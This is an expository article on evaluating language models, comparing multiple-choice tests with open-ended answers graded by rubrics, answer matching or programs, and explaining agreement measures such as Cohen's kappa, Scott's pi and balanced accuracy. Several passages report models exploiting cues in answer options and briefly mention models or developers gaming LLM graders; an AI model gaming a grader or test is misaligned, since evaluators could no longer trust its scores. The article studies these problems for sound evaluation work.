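# Moving language model evaluation from multiple choice to open-ended answers graded with verifiable rubrics

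## Answer formats, rubrics and measures of agreement

Evaluating a language model means giving it a set of tasks and scoring what it produces. Testers use the scores to compare models and to decide whether a model is good enough, or safe enough, for some use. A benchmark is a set of tasks published so that others can run it too. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, in which the model picks one of the options given with each question. An open-ended answer is one the model writes without seeing any options, and it may run from a few words to a long report. Most people who use a language model want it to write something, so open-ended answers are closer to real use, but they are much harder to grade.

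### The multiple-choice item

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, a correct option and some wrong options, called distractors. An answer key contains the letter of the correct option for each item. A program compares the model's letter with the key for each item and reports the share of matches as accuracy. A model that guesses at random among ten options gets about 10%.

Evaluators like multiple choice because the answer key sets the score of every option before any model takes the test. Scoring takes almost no time, and anyone with the key and the model's responses can reproduce the result. Livingston adds a reason from human exams in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, a 2009 overview from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). People can answer many multiple-choice questions in an hour, so the test covers more of the subject and scores depend less on which questions happen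 to be chosen.

Frederick J. Kelly, an American education researcher, is usually credited with inventing the multiple-choice test. According to Hack Education's *Multiple Choice Testing Machines* (2015), his 1914 doctoral thesis addressed how different teachers gave different marks to student work. His remedy was a timed reading test with predetermined answers, which pupils could finish without writing a sentence. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) dates the format to an article Kelly published in 1916, but a Kansas state press had already printed his *The Kansas silent reading test* in 1915. IBM began selling a machine to score such tests in 1937. Removing the answer options brings back the disagreement between graders that Kelly wanted to eliminate.

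Educational testers also kept the older constructed-response question, in which the test taker has to produce the answer. Livingston applies the term to questions whose answers range from a single word to the design of a laboratory experiment. He argues that a student who recognises the right answer in a list may be unable to supply it unprompted. The drawbacks are that each question takes longer to answer, scoring is slow, and two scorers may give the same response different marks.

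### The grading problem

Chandak and colleagues formalize the general problem. A model answers a question $Q$ with a response $R$, and the grader has to decide whether $R \in A_Q$, where $A_Q$ is the set of all correct answers to $Q$. An answer can be any finite piece of text.

If $A_Q$ has only one member, a program can grade an answer by comparing two strings. Usually $A_Q$ has many members. For example, MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, includes a question about the total change in entropy when fourteen grams of nitrogen double their volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose exactly the entropy that the gas gains. "0", "0 J/K", "none" and a paragraph that ends "so the total does not change" all belong to $A_Q$, and nobody could list every member in advance.

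Multiple choice makes the list unnecessary. The model receives $Q$ with one correct answer $a$ and distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, none of which is in $A_Q$, and it scores only if it returns $a$. Comparing strings works again because $a$ is the only member of $A_Q$ among the options. In MMLU-Pro, the nitrogen question has ten options, and the key is G, "0".

Multiple choice changes the task, because the model has to separate $a$ from the distractors instead of producing a member of $A_Q$. Chandak and colleagues compare the two tasks by imagining a perfect solver for each. A perfect verifier, which can determine whether any response is correct, could answer every multiple-choice question by checking each option in turn. But a perfect chooser relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct, so it could not verify a single response that may be wrong. Choosing is in this sense the easier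 task. That alone doesn't prove that multiple-choice scores are misleading, but models can beat chance on several benchmarks when given only the options, without the question, which is at least a bad sign.

### Four formats, from closed to open

*Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) orders exam questions by how tightly each format constrains the response, from multiple choice to performances. The same ordering suits questions for language models, with multiple choice, as in the ten-option nitrogen question, again the most constrained format.

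The next format is the short answer with a reference. The evaluator removes the options and stores "0 J/K" as the reference answer, and the grader decides whether the response means the same thing. This method is called answer matching when the grader is a language model. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answered the nitrogen question with 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone, so the response does not match. Matching replaces the hard question of whether $R \in A_Q$ with the easier question of whether $R$ is equivalent to $a$ in the context of $Q$. The two questions have the same answer only if every correct response is a rewording of the reference. If a question has several different correct answers and the evaluator stored only one, the grader will produce false fails, meaning it will reject correct responses.

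In *The generated response option item*, Cook and Clauser (2015) proposed a format for medical exams that falls between multiple choice and open-ended answers. The test taker types some text and then picks from the stored answers that contain it. For example, someone who types "guinea" on a geography question gets Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea. The test taker has to recall at least part of the answer, and the scoring stays exact.

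In a third format, a program checks the answer. In mathematics, software can accept 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 alike because it tests whether two expressions are equal. Sometimes the program needs no reference answer. If the task is to write down an odd number, $A_Q$ is infinite, but the program can check any response by dividing it by two. Chandak and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which the task is to produce a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop. A program can look for the loop directly. Comparing the response with a stored graph would mean testing whether the two have the same structure, which is much harder to compute and would also reject every other valid graph. This format also includes running a model's code against a set of tests.

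The most open format is the long answer that a grader scores with a rubric. Livingston's example is a science question on which the scorer gives two points for a correct explanation of a phenomenon, one for stating the general principle behind it, and one for another valid example of the principle. Chandak and colleagues' formal account fits this format less well, because it assumes that every response is either in $A_Q$ or outside it, and an explanation can be half right.

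### Rubrics and criteria

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with points or levels, for scoring a response. A criterion is one requirement in the rubric, which the grader judges separately. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, writes a rubric as a set of pairs $(c_k, w_k)$, where $c_k$ is a pass-or-fail requirement and $w_k$ is its weight. A grader $v$ returns 1 if the response $y$ satisfies $c_k$ and 0 if it does not. A common way to get a score from this is to take the share of the total weight that the response earned:

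$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer to Livingston's science question that explains the phenomenon and gives a second example, but does not state the principle, earns 3 of 4 points, or 0.75. The grader makes three yes-or-no decisions instead of judging whether the answer as a whole is correct.

Some graders can give a third verdict. The default instructions in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, offer "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", with the last reserved for rare cases. They also allow negative criteria, which describe errors, so "met" means the error is present.

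Rubrics come in three main types. With a holistic rubric, the scorer reads the whole response and gives it a single number, using descriptions of a typical response at each level and sample answers, including borderline ones. An analytic rubric has separate points for separate features, as in the science example, and may allow partial credit for each. In a yes-or-no rubric, every criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the response. Livingston reports that two scorers are more likely to agree under analytic than holistic scoring. He says analytic scoring works only when the question writer can list the features that matter and the quality of the answer doesn't depend on how they interact. The quality of prose often does depend on such interactions or on features that are hard to list, and examiners then score it holistically.

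The vocabulary of rubrics is not settled, so two evaluators who both say they used a rubric may have done quite different things. Livingston treats a list of yes-or-no questions as the purest kind of analytic rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, treats such a list as a separate type, "atomic", and places HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, in that type. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines a rubric by its scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, a definition that fits checklists poorly.

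A criterion is verifiable if independent graders can reach the same verdict on it from the response and the stated evidence. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example of a bad criterion, and the good version adds that the capital is Ottawa. The addition lets a grader decide from the response alone, without relying on what they happen to know.

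Some researchers use "verifiable" more narrowly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a criterion is verifiable only if a program can extract the relevant content and check it against a known target, and all other criteria are "fuzzy". By that standard, "explains that the surroundings lose the entropy the gas gains" would be fuzzy, even if every competent reader agreed on whether an answer met it. The wider sense is more useful for long answers, because few of the qualities that make an explanation good can be checked that way. But in the wider sense, whether a criterion is verifiable is partly an empirical question, since graders may disagree about a criterion that its author meant to be clear.

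### Measuring agreement

To check a grader against human judgment, an evaluator compares its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same sample of answers. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, and researchers report it widely. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported percent agreement between language models and human experts, with values from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%.

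Those figures say less than they seem to. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey, explain that some agreement always comes from luck, and that the amount varies from study to study. It is higher when there are fewer possible verdicts, and higher again when one verdict is much more common than the other. Chance-corrected measures subtract it:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

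Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random at their usual rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both use this formula and differ only in $P_e$. Kappa uses each grader's own pass rate. If one grader passes a share $p$ of answers and the other a share $q$, then $P_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Pi uses the average of the two rates, $m = (p+q)/2$, for both graders, so $P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$.

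Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because kappa can rise when a grader and people pass different numbers of answers, even if they agree no more often. Suppose people and a grader each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 70. Kappa and pi are both 0.40. If people instead pass 35 and the grader passes those 35 plus 30 more, they still agree on 70 and pi is still 0.40. But kappa rises to 0.45, although all 30 of the grader's errors are now false passes, meaning wrong answers marked as correct.

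Balanced accuracy instead treats the human verdicts as correct. It is the average of the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Right and wrong answers therefore each count for half of the score, however rare either is.

An extreme case shows how far apart these measures can be. People pass 90 of 100 answers, and a useless grader passes all 100.

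| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | $P_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$; then $(0.90 - 0.90)/(1 - 0.90)$ | 0 |
| Scott's pi | $P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$; then $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$ | about −0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | (90/90 + 0/10) / 2 | 50% |

This grader agrees with people 90% of the time without reading any of the answers. The problem is visible in all three of the other measures. For example, its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss would get.

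Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators should choose graders by their balanced accuracy. Let $x$ be the true share of responses with some property. A grader that detects the property at rate TPR, and falsely reports it at rate FPR, will measure that share as $y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$. A true difference $\Delta x$ between two models is therefore measured as $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot \Delta x$. The factor $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures always rank graders the same way.

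Their first example is a set of 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of these and wrongly flags 133 others; Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% to A's 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% to 75%. A true gap of ten points between two models would appear as about six points with A and five with B. A's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because it flags more responses overall, which makes its measured rate noisier. Dividing each judge's J by the standard deviation of its verdicts gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three random judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

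Collot and colleagues also object to kappa and pi on principle, arguing that these measure whether two raters are consistent and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That seems right where the truth is known, as with a checked numerical answer. But the human verdict is often an opinion, and two experts would differ on some answers. The natural comparison is then how well the experts agree with each other, and a chance-corrected measure treats both raters alike.

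All of these measures work on separate verdicts, but rubric totals are numbers, and a grader who gives 7 where a person gave 8 has done better than one who gives 2. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) takes the size of the disagreement into account. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) describe reliability as the variance from real differences between the things measured, divided by that variance plus the variance from error. With a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. As a rule of thumb, they call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. They apply these bands to the 95% confidence interval, which can easily span two of them. A low ICC can also mean that the answers in the sample were all about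 equally good.

The ICC has ten forms, and for grading the most important choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose people give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and a grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The consistency form is 1, because the grader always gives exactly two points more. The usual absolute-agreement form for a single rater is 0.77. The extra points do no harm if the purpose is to rank models and every model gets the same two, but they do matter if the purpose is to determine how many points a model deserves.

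## Deciding whether to leave multiple choice

An evaluator who removes the options from a test gives up exact scoring. The main reason to do so is that options help some models more than others, which can change the ranking. The size of this effect varies a great deal between studies, though, and some of it comes from how researchers grade the open-ended answers.

### How options help a model

Suppose a model is asked for the value of $x$ that solves an equation. If the question lists options, the model can substitute each value until one fits instead of solving the equation. The list also exposes mistakes, because a result that matches no option must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically first tried to solve the question without using the options and, if their result was not listed, tried again or checked the options one at a time.

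Eliminating wrong options takes less knowledge than knowing the right answer. A model that can rule out two of four options will, on average, get half of such questions right by guessing between the remaining two.

Options can also differ in ways unrelated to the subject. In HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) links this mismatch to the unusually high scores that models get on HellaSwag when they aren't shown the questions.

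Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, give a smaller example. A school science question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

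### What the options alone give away

Chandak and colleagues measured how much information of this kind popular benchmarks contain. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without showing it the question. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had them. Otherwise they trained the classifier on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column below shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the classifier closed, so that tests with different numbers of options can be compared.

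| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Classifier | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |

On MMMU-Pro the classifier saw neither the question nor the image.

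Adding options did not make the answers harder to guess. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with the extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. The classifier scored higher on it than on MMLU, although chance is much lower. The classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options. Attempts to remove the cues have not worked well either. Version 2 of TruthfulQA, which has a single wrong option per question, came out after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected partly to be harder to guess without the question, but the classifier scored 93% on it, against 87% on HellaSwag.

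High choice-only accuracy does not show that a model relies on these cues when it is also given the question. The classifier was trained on items from the same source, and without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The question also gives a model better evidence than the style of the options, and if the model can answer correctly without the cue, the cue makes no difference.

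In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) directly tested whether models rely on the options alone. They used a contrast set, which pairs questions that have the same options but different answers. One question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and its partner asks what increases moisture. The options for both are "the sun" and "rain". A model that relied on the options alone would pick the same option for both questions and get one wrong. On 820 commonsense questions, none of the 12 models showed this pattern.

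A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can still be using real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 newer models only the options from three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but many recalled facts, rejected false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When models guessed the missing question on ARC, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% if they answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of these questions in training. Still, these results make it hard to treat choice-only accuracy as a simple measure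 of cheating.

Multiple choice is still a poor measure of how well a model produces answers. Inferring a question from its answer choices is a skill, but few users need it. A contrast set can only catch a model that ignores the question. Elimination and working backward from the choices both use the question, so a model could rely heavily on them and still pass.

### The same questions with and without options

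*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared the two formats with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. In the main conditions, models received the question alone, the options alone, the question with its options, or the question first and the options only after reasoning about it. In other versions, "No other option is correct" replaced one option.

Some gain from options is just luck. If a model can answer a share $A_{FT}$ of questions in free text and guesses at random among $k$ options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$. Raman and colleagues call anything above that exploitation:

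$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model that scores 60% in free text should therefore get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, $E$ is 20 points.

Every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Nearly all of these scored above 90% with options, while OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without them. Almost every model beat its luck-adjusted score, so guessing could not explain the difference. Choosing the option nearest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, though it explained 86% of such cases for Gemma 3 12B, a small non-reasoning model.

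The measured gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores may be somewhat too large. A program graded the free-text answers by testing whether they were numerically or algebraically equal to the reference. This avoids the biases of an LLM grader, but the program will reject a correct answer written in a form it can't handle. Any such errors lower the free-text score and make the options look more helpful than they are.

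Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. An evaluator may therefore be able to keep multiple choice by showing the question, letting the model finish reasoning, and then showing the options and asking for a single letter. Most reasoning models can't do this, because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. For these models, Raman and colleagues sometimes replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct" in the options shown after the initial reasoning. Accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than on the ordinary test.

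Writing harder distractors is a popular alternative, and MMLU-Pro is the best-known attempt. When models saw only the answer options and not the question, most scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, after adjusting for chance. But non-reasoning models still got 5% to 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score, two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU. Distractors that fool a model that answers immediately may not fool one that examines each option in turn.

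This seems to conflict with the results from Chandak and colleagues' classifier, for which MMLU-Pro was easier to guess than MMLU. The likely reason is that a classifier trained on distractors from one language model can learn the patterns in them, while a model seeing the test for the first time cannot.

Teachers often use a pupil's wrong choice to find out what the pupil misunderstood, but this works less well with language models. The wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made, according to the lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*.

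### How well a correct choice predicts a good answer

Average scores can hide how often the two formats give different results for the same question. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats item by item, asking each of 1,080 questions once with four options and once as an open-ended question that LLM graders scored with a rubric. The benchmark uses audio recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours, so the results may not carry over to text.

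For the five proprietary models tested, open-ended answers earned an average of 54% of the available points on questions the model had got right in multiple choice, and 34% on questions it had got wrong. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.65, meaning that an open-ended answer to a question the model got right in multiple choice would outscore one to a question it got wrong 65% of the time, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 would mean that the first answer always scores higher, and 0.5 would mean that the multiple-choice result doesn't help predict which answer scores higher.

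Huang and colleagues counted an open-ended answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the points and as a fail if it earned at most 20%. About 39% of the answers fell in between.

| | Open-ended pass | Open-ended fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

One question was when the first customer testimonial begins. All five models picked 08:12 from the list, but none could give that time without the options. Two quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial but placed it at the wrong time. Options can also mislead models. On a summary question, all five gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

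Multiple choice may still be useful despite an AUC of 0.65. Lucky guesses among four options would pull the AUC below 1 even if both formats measured the same ability. The rubrics also require more than the options do, since most of the criteria for supporting details require a timestamp. But the ranking also changed, with Gemini 3 Flash fourth of the five models in multiple choice and first on the open-ended questions.

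Chandak and colleagues found a similar mismatch in text using MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can check. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Scott's pi between the multiple-choice results and the checked free-form answers was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer.

### Scores fall, but rankings do not always change

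For a public leaderboard, a change in the models' ranking matters more than a drop in every score. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on the questions from GPQA-Diamond (hard graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro that people had judged answerable without options. They graded the responses by answer matching, which agrees with human graders about as well as people agree with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by over 20%, and the best model reached 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved in multiple choice may therefore still have room to measure improvement when its questions are open-ended.

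The models' rankings changed on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several small proprietary models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chandak and colleagues think these models rose because their developers optimize them for conversation. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but some of the movement is surely noise, since the GPQA-Diamond set had only 126 questions and a score of 60% on that many has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

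*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about one day's news, with and without five answer options. Scores fell without the options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the models' ranking did not change, whichever grader was used. The ranking was less likely to change because the questions were factual with short answers and only six models were compared.

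Results on images vary even within one study. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, compared the rankings of seven models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third.

The choice of grader affects any comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video questions, an LLM grader rated each open-ended answer from 0 to 100. On a typical version of the test, about 80% of answers were rated between those extremes, so the size of the gap between the two scores depended largely on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 60 or more, multiple choice gave the higher score in every condition, and the gap widened as the pass mark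 rose. The reference answer was the text of the correct option, so a system that described the right event in other words could lose credit. The study does not estimate how much of the gap comes from this.

An evaluator can expect scores to fall when the answer options are removed, but cannot know whether the models' ranking will change without running both formats on the same questions.

### Multiple-choice scoring is not always exact

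An answer key is exact, but the grader still has to work out which letter the model's response chose. Models that reason first may write several paragraphs without clearly stating a letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods for identifying the chosen option with the judgments of people who read 1,000 responses from eight small models.

When the prompt required a fixed answer format, a program that searched for phrases such as "The answer is C" agreed with people almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. When the prompt told the model to reason first, kappa fell to 0.84. Kappa for the best alternative, a language model trained to extract answers called xFinder, also fell, from 0.98 to 0.90. However, requiring a fixed format lowered models' scores on science and mathematics questions by 2.5 points.

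Using a language model to extract the letter also brings back some weaknesses of an LLM grader. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. People would mark these as invalid, but the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. The models that wrote the responses had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may state their choices more clearly.

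The order and labels of the options also affect scores. Many models favour certain positions, such as the first option. Evaluators can correct for this by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. Rosenthal and colleagues did so, then varied only the labels and punctuation, for example "(a)" instead of "A.", in 48 combinations. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first of seven models, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. One cause was that some models' software merges a bracket and a letter into a single unit, so the letter the model has to return never appears by itself in its input. Larger models were not reliably more stable. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy does not always indicate how sensitive it is to option order.

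Evaluators can fix most of these faults by testing several formats, publishing the exact prompt and checking a sample of extracted letters by hand, so the faults are more a reason to run multiple choice carefully than to abandon it.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

The best argument for keeping multiple choice is that open-ended answers are harder to score. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), in its review of earlier work, says that leaving multiple choice "shifts the problem to answer scoring", where LLM graders can be biased, inconsistent and open to manipulation. A model that picks the wrong option gets no credit, however persuasive its explanation, but an LLM grader might accept a vague answer or one that lists several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues favour answer matching but did not test it against models that try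 to deceive the grader. They also concede that multiple choice is more reliable for what it claims to measure, performance on a multiple-choice test.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber criticize multiple choice at length but do not want to drop it. The usual alternative is to give models typical user requests and have people or language models judge the responses. Balepur et al. object that this is hard to extend to every subject multiple choice now covers, that the scoring is subjective and hard to reproduce, and that developers can easily game it. They think multiple choice suits testing comprehension of a given text and testing whether a model can validate objective facts. For other purposes they recommend short written answers, or a hybrid in which the model picks an option and explains why. The hybrid keeps an exact score for the choice, but somebody still has to grade the explanation.

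Most of the proposed repairs for multiple choice come from educational testing. The simplest is to follow published rules for writing items. One rule is that all options should be of the same kind, which a car engine listed among kitchen objects would break. The same person or model should also write both the right and the wrong options, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. Contrast sets can show whether models ignore the question, and writing new questions regularly makes it less likely that a model has seen the test in training.

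Negative marking takes away points for wrong answers and lets the model decline to answer. With $k$ options, a penalty of $1/(k-1)$ makes a random guess worth zero on average. This rewards well-calibrated confidence, but it doesn't stop models from exploiting cues in the options. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which scores 41% on MMLU-Pro without reading the questions, would still earn $0.41 - 0.59/9$, or about 0.34 points per question.

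Item response theory finds bad questions by looking at who gets them right. In a common version, a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose two questions each defeat all models but one. If the exception is the best model, the question is probably just hard. If it is the worst, the key may be wrong, and this shows up as a negative $a$. The plain share of models that answer correctly would be the same for both. Evaluators can drop items with a negative $a$ and keep those that are difficult and separate models well.

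These repairs improve the questions, and an evaluator who keeps multiple choice should adopt them. But even a perfectly written item would still let a model work backward from the options instead of producing its own answer.

### Which format for which purpose

The choice should depend first on how the model will be used. If it will choose among supplied candidates, such as when ranking search results or grading other models' answers, multiple choice is close to the real task and there is no reason to leave it. But such uses are a small minority. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, while multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

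If the model will have to produce answers and a program can check them, as in much of mathematics and code, the evaluator should remove the options. Scoring stays exact and almost nothing is lost. When the answer is a short fact with essentially one correct version, answer matching is the natural replacement for multiple choice. Cost is rarely an obstacle. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with most of the graders they tried, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. Explanations, advice and reports need a rubric.

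Multiple choice remains the better format for some tests of knowledge. Evaluators should keep it if they cannot check a grader against human judgments, because an unchecked grader can distort scores more than the answer options do. They should also keep it if their questions make no sense without the options and would take too much work to rewrite. In both cases, they should report the score as a measure of how well the model recognizes answers.

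Reporting both formats makes sense when a decision depends on how models rank, when an established benchmark changes format and readers need to compare old results with new ones, or when developers have a strong incentive to tune their models to the grader. Both scores should come from the same questions, with the multiple-choice score adjusted for guessing. If a model does well only on multiple choice, it may be relying on the options, or the grader may be rejecting correct open-ended answers. If it does well only on open-ended questions, a misleading distractor or an incorrectly extracted answer letter may have lowered its multiple-choice score, but Chandak and colleagues point out that evaluators should also suspect the model of exploiting the grader. In either case, the evaluator should read a sample of the answers on which the two formats disagree before trusting either score.

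## Rewriting questions so they stand without options

Evaluators who want open-ended answers usually start from an existing multiple-choice test. For some questions, they can simply delete the options and use the text of the correct one as the reference answer. Many other questions are incomplete without their options, and a model can lose credit for a good answer if they are converted the same way.

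### What the options contribute

One biology question in MMLU-Pro is about which components of eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus) are missing from bacteria. The correct option lists six, including the nuclear membrane, histones and mitochondria. Without the options to show how long a list is expected, someone might reasonably answer "a nucleus and mitochondria". But Chandak and colleagues instruct their grader to accept a response only if it covers everything in the reference answer, so this one would fail.

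The options had also determined which answer was best. One distractor is "Centrioles, lysosomes, microtubules", and bacteria generally lack those too, so the correct option is better mainly because it is more complete. Exam questions often ask for the "best" or "most likely" answer, that is, the best or most likely of those listed, so the wording has no clear meaning without the list.

Options can also exclude answers that would otherwise be right. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024), an early project to convert multiple-choice tests, gives the example "Which of these is a prime number?", which has one correct answer among the options 4, 7, 9 and 15 but infinitely many without them. In the nitrogen question, Gemma 3 27B's answer of 2.89 J/K is not among the options, which suggests that the question means something else. Even when shown the options, Gemma did not reinterpret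 the question and picked 3.2 J/K as the closest value.

Some questions contain little information apart from their options. For example, "Which of the following statements is true?" cannot be answered without them.

### Two tests for each question

Chandak and colleagues checked whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer, not counting rewordings of that answer. Two of them independently rated each question from 1 to 5 on both properties, searching the web when needed. They kept a question only if both raters gave it at least 4 on each property.

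A question can be clear without its options and still have more than one correct answer. For example, the duodenum, the jejunum and the ileum are all correct answers to "Which structure is part of the small intestine?" Uniqueness is harder to judge than clarity because the rater has to think of correct answers that are not in the dataset. It helps to have several strong models answer the question, so that the rater can check whether any response that does not match the reference is also correct.

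The results of the two tests suggest what to do with the question:

| Result | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, with one answer | Keep it | "Let x = 1. What is x << 3 in Python 3?" (8) |
| Unclear what kind of answer it wants | Narrow it | Ask for one named quantity, with its unit |
| Specific, with a few correct answers | List them all as references | Parts of the small intestine |
| Many good answers that differ in quality | Broaden it and write a rubric | "What should the investigators conclude, and why?" |
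| No question without the options | Discard it | "Which of the following statements is true?" |

Narrowing a question can make it easier. An evaluator could reword the nitrogen question to ask for the entropy change "of the gas and its surroundings together". That would remove any doubt about what "total" means, but it would also remove most of the difficulty, because Gemma's mistake was to leave out the surroundings. A physicist would probably say that "total" already includes the surroundings, in which case the question should stay as it is.

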